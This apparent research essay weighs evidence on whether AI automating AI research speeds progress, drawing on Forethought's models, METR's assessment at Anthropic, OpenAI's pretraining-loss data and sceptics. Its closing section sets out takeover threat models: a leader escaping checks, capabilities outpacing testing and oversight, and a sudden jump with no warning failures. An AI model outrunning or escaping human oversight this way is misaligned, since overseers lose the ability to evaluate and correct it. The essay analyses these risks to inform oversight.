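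The number of tokens is easier to estimate than how many of them equal a day of human work. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day based on its hardware, and about 20 trillion based on the messages ChatGPT sends. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for each hour of human work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000, which is still around ten times the combined staff of the leading AI companies.

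These figures describe what the chips could do if they stopped serving customers and the AI were good enough. Actual use is far smaller. In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to an OpenAI measurement cited by Li and colleagues. Some people use agents far more. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June the top 1% of daily users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

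Making the research workforce thousands of times larger would speed up progress by a smaller factor. Forethought's August 2025 report describes a hypothetical company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI ones, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour, but the report's central guess is that software progress would be only eight times faster, with a range from two to 32.

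In a simple formula for the pace of AI progress, Forethought gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. On a fixed stock of chips, thinking 30 times faster therefore speeds up progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less because they also duplicate one another's work. With a duplication parameter of 0.6, this increase speeds up progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8 times. Together, the two changes make progress 15 times faster, compared with 7.7 times if the whole 900-fold increase came from extra copies. For a company with 2,000 human researchers, 20 million AI researchers would be a 10,000-fold increase, but by this formula progress would be only 16 times faster.

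The other evidence is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be at the imagined company. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought converts this to 10 for software alone. When the researchers estimated the sources of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the implied figure was 28 instead of 10, so the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. Forethought chose 8, lower than most of its estimates, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easy improvements.

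*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, gives estimates of a fivefold speed-up from AI that codes better than any human and a 417-fold speed-up from AI that is also a better researcher. The speed-up may depend much more on how good the AI researchers are than on how many there are.

### How finely can research be divided?

In the formula, every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, so enough researchers could make it arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. Repeating the same research doesn't help either, because a second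 copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing, whereas a second factory makes more robots.

AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips can run more experiments at once without making any of them shorter. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that some problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making also have to be solved step by step. Researchers also have to coordinate. A million AIs are useful only if they can find a million different things worth doing and learn from one another's results.

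Trammell therefore adds to the model a limit on how many researchers a laboratory can use productively at once. Better tools, such as software that manages teams of AI agents, raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the workforce, the usual results still hold. If it rises more slowly, acceleration is weaker and may disappear. With the values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues use, progress would keep accelerating only if each doubling of software quality raised the limit by more than about 65%.

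Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge, so they don't need years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell thinks this could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers a laboratory can use. But copies of one model have similar biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a hundred people would. Trammell expects better training to eventually make AI teams more varied.

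We can infer little about the limit from past data, because research has usually had fewer researchers than it could use. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measuring how much each team achieves in a fixed time. Until someone does this, we won't know whether the limit is a thousand AI researchers or a hundred million. The limit would apply only to the number of researchers, so progress could still speed up if each one became more intelligent.

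### How long does each round take?

Generation time is how long one full round of the loop takes. Ord proves that progress cannot have a vertical asymptote unless generation time shrinks towards zero. Each round adds only a finite amount, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many rounds, which fit into a finite period only if they get shorter quickly enough.

Suppose the first round takes six months and each later round takes 0.76 times as long as the one before. The rounds last 6, 4.6, 3.5 and 2.6 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 25 months. Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The laboratory reaches this floor in the fourth round and completes only six rounds in the same 25 months. Because only a finite number of rounds can now fit into any finite period, there is no asymptote, however much each round achieves.

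Rounds can also shrink towards zero too slowly to produce an asymptote. If round n takes 6/n months, so that the rounds last 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on, the first hundred take 31 months and the total grows without limit. The size of the gains matters much less. If the rounds shrink fast enough, equal gains in each round are enough for an asymptote, but gains that halve each round are not, because their total is finite.

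Doubling time can mislead here. If every round takes three months, but capability doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second and rises 16-fold in the third, the doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5 and then to 0.75. If this pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but there is still no asymptote because the rounds never get shorter. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times.

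Li and colleagues prove that a fixed delay removes the asymptote but still allows growth faster than exponential. Their theorem holds for a similar reason. If improvements take three months to reach the research workforce, the labour available during any three-month period depends entirely on improvements made before that period began. That labour is finite, so progress during the period is finite too, and the same holds for every later period.

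The delay matters long before progress nears an asymptote. In a rough numerical solution of the equation, using Chan and colleagues' values and a three-month delay, progress takes three to four years to become ten times faster, instead of 17 months. The range depends on how fast the workforce was already growing. By the time progress reached that pace, software would have improved at least a hundred-million-fold, compared with about 370-fold without the delay.

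This result holds only if every improvement has to wait, and some would not. Ord points out that feedback loops can take anywhere from seconds, for a change to an agent's scaffolding, to decades, for a new way of making chips. But an AI that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of gains. Ord considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while automation shortened each round, become a fast exponential once the rounds could not get any shorter, and finally level off.

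The most obvious limit on the loop's speed is the training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. A company can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training run. It can also use more efficient training to finish sooner, but then it can't use the same efficiency gain to produce a more capable model. If progress becomes ten times faster and training has to keep up, a 90-day run must shrink to nine days, which uses up a tenfold efficiency gain.

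Forethought accounted for training time in a variant of its model. In a typical accelerating case, software then has to double six times instead of five before the pace of progress doubles, and the main results barely change. But the variant assumes that training time can keep shrinking for as long as progress accelerates. Ord expects it to reach a minimum, and there is good reason to agree, because a training run includes steps that must happen in sequence.

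### How much better can software get?

The loop could stall well below the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the best that neural networks can do on existing chips and the information that training data contain. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, new internet data will probably not appear fast enough to sustain today's pace. Models can instead train on problems with checkable answers, which works well in mathematics and coding, but in a field like biology, feedback may have to come from slow and expensive experiments.

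Forethought estimates how much further AI software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 calculations to train and will then do as much with each unit of computing power as a human expert. By these numbers, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient as the AI's training, so AI software could improve at least that much. Both numbers are uncertain, so Forethought allows for a gap of between 100-fold and a million-fold.

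Human learning could also be more efficient than it is. Forethought guesses how much each of seven changes might help:

| Change | Possible efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data relative to the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the learning spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological limits on the brain's design | 3 to 100 times |
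| Combining the best genetic variations among people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Faster communication than human language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these gains gives a combined gain of about 7,000 to 10^14. Forethought lowers the top figure to 10^10 because it looks extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

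The largest entry in the table relies on an analogy with language models, which learn most efficiently from about 20 tokens of text per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but, at one data point a second, receives only about 10^9 data points in 30 years. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller brain with more data could learn as much with about 30,000 times less computation. Forethought acknowledges that brains might follow a completely different rule. The figure of one data point a second is also rather arbitrary.

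Even the low end of the range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude far exceeds the measured gains that Forethought cites. The clearest of these is a roughly 100-fold rise in the efficiency of training a GPT-2-level model over three years. I would treat the range as a reason to think the ceiling may be distant, but not as a measurement of it.

An earlier estimate provides little independent support because it relies on the same comparison with human learning. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, put the room for software progress at about 13 orders of magnitude, but called their work a rough note. They also estimated that better chips could add about six orders of magnitude and that making more chips, using energy captured on Earth, could add five, though these gains would come from the slower hardware loops.

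### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's August 2025 report combines the first jump, the returns to research effort and the ceiling in a simulation. The simulation starts when AI takes over all AI research and keeps the number of chips fixed. In each run, it draws the inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
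| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Number of times the pace doubles if parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Effective training compute, which counts both extra chips and better software, has recently grown tenfold a year. Each order of magnitude of room for improvement therefore equals one year of progress at that pace.

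The simulation calculates how long each successive doubling of software takes. Before the jump, a doubling takes three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling afterward to about 11 days. After each doubling, the simulation lowers r by a fixed amount so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress slows from then on. Forethought says this pattern could easily be wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse early or hold up until software is close to its limits.

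In about 60% of the runs, more than three years of AI progress happens in one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years of progress does. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from chips, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

The one-year results depend mostly on the first speed-up. If software progress jumped to six times its old pace and stayed there, one year would bring three years' worth of overall progress. The assumed distribution gives about a 60% chance that the first speed-up is greater than six times. The table makes the same comparison for the other results, ignoring the ceiling in the right-hand column.

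| AI progress compressed | Simulation | If the first speed-up stayed constant |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years into 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years into 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years into 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years into 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out, so the headline figures depend almost entirely on a guess about the first jump and are weak evidence for self-sustaining acceleration. Acceleration matters much more over four months. It doubles the chance of making three years of progress in that time, and ten years of progress would be impossible without it.

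Forethought calls the simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns against trusting the exact numbers. It concludes more broadly that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times faster, and might be more than ten times faster. Progress would not be 30 times faster without a major new paradigm, because that would take 30 orders of magnitude of improvement.

Some assumptions probably make the results too high. In the simulation, nobody pauses the research for safety or legal checks, and extra labour can always partly make up for scarce chips (σ is 1). Weaker AI may also have made many of the easy improvements before the simulation starts. Keeping the number of chips fixed lowers the results, since a real company would probably keep buying more.

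In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%. But Forethought also gave this variant a higher r and a more distant ceiling, so the increase doesn't show that a gradual start makes such rapid progress more likely.

### More efficient or smarter?

Three years of progress in these units is a thousandfold rise in effective training compute, but we can't directly infer from that what the resulting AI could do. Forethought relies on AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the effects of a millionfold rise, which might produce 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. If the original AI were as good as top human experts, the new systems would surpass those experts by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one.

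If the gains were spread evenly, a thousandfold rise would bring half as much progress on a logarithmic scale, or about 32 times as many researchers, thinking twice as fast and ahead of the best human by perhaps one and a half times the gap between a median researcher and a top one. The number of copies and their speed can be measured. The claim about capability is much weaker, because no agreed scale measures that gap and nobody knows what a researcher three such gaps above the best human would be like.

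The translation also assumes that extra effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past. Forethought thinks this arguably overstates future progress, because companies may have to spend a lot of compute on generating good training data. But new designs could make better use of extra compute than past ones did, in which case the assumption could understate progress.

Whether the loop accelerates also depends on how much capability rises with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues make this a separate factor in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so if capability rises too little, progress can slow even when research yields large efficiency gains. A company could instead use those gains to run more copies of its AI, but as Tadepalli argues, copies cannot do tasks that the original cannot do.

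Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would let current designs and training methods succeed in domains where no algorithm can score the answers. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions the common inference that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. An AI needs a supply of problems to get good at solving them, and many real problems come to light only when people use AI in the outside world. Making training a thousand times more efficient would not make those problems appear any sooner.

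## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

Most forecasts of the feedback loop start from the day AI takes over all AI research. AI already does part of that work, so progress should have sped up somewhat if the premise is roughly right. The most direct test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

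### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

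The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the newer trend at 29 points a year, which implies the earlier trend was about 15.

That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

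Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no other change in pace. Including unreleased internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, but it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic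 risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but not all of the evidence behind METR's overall judgment.

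The index also covers only well-specified tasks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not extend to messier work.

### Did AI cause the doubling?

METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, an 80% share would mean AI alone made progress about 1.7 times faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher favoured one of these other factors as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

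The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes instead that Anthropic may simply have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, a year later than OpenAI did. Writing after METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that dates from 2024, nostalgebraist observes that Epoch AI's index also shows the pace doubling in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, so the pace at the frontier did not quadruple. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they were not yet good enough.

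Other data confirm that reasoning models can change the trend without automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities accelerated in the same few months that companies adopted reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning. One of its four metrics showed no acceleration. It comes from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training had not targeted.

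The alternative fits the public data about as well as METR's explanation. It would also explain why the figure drops to 1.4 when other developers are included, since they accelerated earlier. But METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The two explanations also lead to different predictions. A delayed gain from a new training method should leave Anthropic with a faster but steady pace, whereas research help from AI should keep growing as the models improve.

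The shape of the curve since October 2025 might distinguish them, but there are too few models to be sure. The commenter dprkay replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one, fits quite well. dprkay suspects that the speed-up was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached two only recently. A strengthening feedback loop would produce a pace that rises in steps like this. However, dprkay also thinks the pattern may be noise, or that the index may tend to form straight lines because people write new benchmarks in response to new models.

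### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A different kind of evidence came on 22 November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed it as a shared measure of progress. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over a text it has not seen. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of about 0.92.

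OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. These rates mean that the typical probability of the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

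Part of the contrast comes from how little loss fell in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this earlier lack of progress explains most of the later fall. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It solved the problem around March 2026 with a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the backlog of human ideas and use computing power it had been unable to use before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be long enough for another large training run.

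gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the default hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. That seems fair. By METR's fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.07 in the three and a quarter years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. Spread evenly over the four years, the total comes to about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the early rate and a third of the late one. Steady research with a delayed release could therefore produce a dramatic bend without any help from AI. A backlog eventually runs out, though, so the fall should slow in 2027 if gw is right.

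The evidence also lacks the size of the training runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from more compute. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but only for Anthropic.

The measurement may also exaggerate the bend. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so a chart that doesn't correct for the change would understate the progress of 2023 and 2024 and make the later fall look steeper. OpenAI also admits that its code sample is small. According to Mowshowitz, Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

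On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This is some support for gw, because the change is less clear at the company whose progress had not stalled. The companies use different texts, so their curves can show whether each has become steeper, but not which company is ahead.

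### Why loss and capability disagree

If OpenAI's models began improving seven times faster in February 2026, capability indices should show a change at around the same time, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's does.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the article that contains Anthropic's loss curve, gives part of the reason. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Some of the article's examples, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), are these:

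| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A 22-point gain would take about a year and a half at the older trend in Anthropic's scores. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

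On 5 December METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a more general explanation. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens. Training that improves a reasoning model's use of extra tokens can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss. The balance between the two abilities has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Gains from longer reasoning could have kept the indices rising while loss was flat, and gains from pretraining could have taken over in 2026. The researchers present this as a possible explanation in a note that received less review than METR's main reports.

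If they are right, the sevenfold figure mostly reflects a change in where OpenAI's progress came from. Takeover arguments depend on AI capabilities growing faster, and the evidence for that is closer to a twofold speedup at one company than a sevenfold one.

### How much of the work does AI do?

Companies' own figures on how much of their work AI does are far more dramatic. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

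None of these numbers measures how much AI has sped up AI progress. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a researcher's week, and AI starts doing all of it instantly. AI now writes 100% of the code, but the researcher finishes projects only about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% of the work takes as long as before.

Researchers can also respond by choosing projects that use more code. A standard economic model captures this by assuming that people keep spending the same share of their time on coding. If that share is a third, eight times as much code doubles a researcher's output (8^⅓ = 2). If it is a fifth, output rises only about 1.5-fold. Kwa (2026) also uses standard economic assumptions in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* and concludes that coding agents alone plausibly make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. But Anthropic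 says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality.

Some of the extra work has little effect on the pace of research. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, the company would be unlikely to have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes were useful but did not save four years of research.

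Forethought's formula implies that even if every researcher became four times as productive, the pace of progress would only double, because experiments need chips as well as people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether the gain is fourfold. A literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI at all if its technical staff worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The article describes this as very unlikely.

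People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's agents. By early 2026, METR thought AI probably did speed developers up but could not measure the effect reliably, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

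The finding that self-reports are unreliable has held up better than the finding of a slowdown. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Anthropic was using the survey to argue that automated research posed very little risk, so unreliable self-reports can mislead in either direction.

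Anthropic's tests of particular research skills don't rely on self-reports. One test has a model make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, Claude agents tried to get a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the researchers had defined, while two people working for about a week closed 23%. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Both tasks had a fixed goal and an automatic score, and AI is already strongest at that kind of work.

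The company has also sorted its research work by level of automation, from delegated tasks up to full autonomy. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that 0% of the work was at the top level. He also warns that reaching that level would not mean AI could build its own successor, because the levels seem to describe single tasks. He thinks people will keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He cites the precedent of software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear.

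That precedent is relevant but not decisive, because a software company has to find customers and learn what they want, whereas an AI laboratory can test many improvements against a benchmark the same day. Narayanan's other objection applies more directly to research. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has by most measures slowed down, and researchers who consult the same few models may converge on the same ideas.

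### What happens outside benchmarks

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam has made the best-known sceptical case. In September 2026, he argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) added data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside these companies with the length implied by benchmark results. The benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The figure from the original *AI 2027* scenario is 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's.

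These large gaps are consistent with Epoch AI's finding that models fall short of its employee standard on real work. They weaken the premise less than their size suggests, because a large gap in performance can amount to a fairly short delay. Anthropic reports that the length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every four months. If performance on real work improved at the same rate as performance on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings, would put it about 20 months behind.

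Naam's more important claim is that the internal figure at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* predicted, so the gap is widening. If that continues, benchmark measures such as AECI overstate the speed-up in useful research ability. But four months is a short period for fitting a growth curve, especially when the companies were changing both their models and the tasks they gave them. Employees who trust AI more may give it harder tasks, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the models improved. The benchmark trend is also partly an extrapolation, because Naam converts scores on Epoch AI's index into task lengths.

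Counting discoveries is a way to measure the speedup without benchmarks or usage data. Cunningham and Rush's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026) counts them in public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Of these, only algorithms is close to AI research, and a company that finds a better way to train models has good reason not to publish it. A rise in public discoveries would show that AI can do original work in fields where results can be checked, but it would not measure how fast research moves inside AI companies.

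### Faster than forecasters expected?

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a 2025 METR pilot study that asked forecasters about the effects of accelerating AI research. Its introduction stated that on recent trends AI agents might match human researchers at difficult projects lasting months "in under a decade". Since then, according to Anthropic, the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete has fallen from about seven months to about four, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in early 2026. At four months per doubling, models would reach tasks of 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, around the start of 2028. At the older rate they would get there about 16 months later. Both dates are for tidy software tasks, though, and research projects are usually messier.

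If METR's central estimate is right, forecasts of the speed-up were also too low. Greenblatt had expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster in 2026, as Mowshowitz reports, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz puts the measured pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, while Naam says reality has fallen far behind that scenario. Their assessments differ because Mowshowitz looks at the speed of progress on benchmarks and Naam looks at the length of real tasks that AI completes.

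METR is uncertain enough that a true speed-up of 1.3 would not surprise it, and in that case Greenblatt's forecast would have been about right.

### Why a doubling does not reveal r

Even if the pace of AI research has doubled, the acceleration may not be self-sustaining. When AI alone drives the growth in research effort, acceleration sustains itself only if r, the returns to that effort, is above 1, and a measured doubling is compatible with almost any value of r.

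In Jones's law, the growth rate of software rises with research input and falls as ideas get harder to find. Suppose that between two measurements software became eight times better and its growth rate doubled. Research input then had to rise enough both to offset three doublings' worth of harder ideas and to double the pace. If D is the number of times that total research input doubled, and λ is 1, then D = 1 + 3β. The value of r, which is 1/β here, depends entirely on how much input the laboratory used:

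| Rise in total research input | Implied β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.33 | 3 |
| 16-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 64-fold | 1.67 | 0.6 |

Once AI did all the research, progress would accelerate strongly in the top row, provided chips were not a bottleneck, and would fade in the bottom row. Someone who saw only the doubled pace could not tell which row applied.

Total input consists of human researchers, AI researchers and the chips for their experiments, and all three have been growing. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, and notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment named hiring as one of the biggest factors. At OpenAI, token use by a 90th-percentile researcher appears to have doubled in about five weeks in the summer of 2026, to $7,500 a day. Companies can afford this because their revenue is rising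 quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

METR's finding about computing power does not remove the problem, because training compute was still growing even though its growth did not speed up. The finding also doesn't cover how much compute grew for experiments and for running AI researchers. A feedback loop that had to run on a fixed stock of chips would have none of that growth.

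A better test would follow one company after its spending had levelled off and see whether the pace of progress kept rising, but no leading company's spending has levelled off. The nearest substitute is a measure of algorithmic progress alongside a full account of inputs, with staff, experiment compute and AI labour listed separately for each period. METR saw much of this information at Anthropic and, according to Lorica, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's redactions include the figures others would need to estimate r.

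## How much acceleration does a takeover argument need?

A takeover argument may not need progress to keep accelerating. Ord points out that if automation made AI progress ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade of progress, along with many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. The size and duration of the speed-up an argument needs depend on how speed leads to a loss of control. Between them, Ord and Chan et al. describe three main possibilities. A developer could get far ahead of everyone who might check its power. Capabilities could change faster than people can test and oversee them. Or AI could improve so much in a single step that nobody sees the early failures that would have served as a warning.

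### How a short lead becomes a large gap

If a rival follows the same path as the leading developer, three months behind, the gap between them is the progress the leader makes in three months. That equals the lead time multiplied by the pace of progress. The same multiplication gives the progress made during anything that takes a fixed time, such as a safety evaluation or the passage of a law. The table measures progress by how long it would have taken at the pace before acceleration.

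| Pace of progress | Gap to a rival three months behind | Progress during a six-week evaluation | Progress during two years of lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 months | 1.4 months | 2 years |
| 2 times the old pace | 6 months | 2.8 months | 4 years |
| 3 times | 9 months | 4.1 months | 6 years |
| 10 times | 30 months | 14 months | 20 years |

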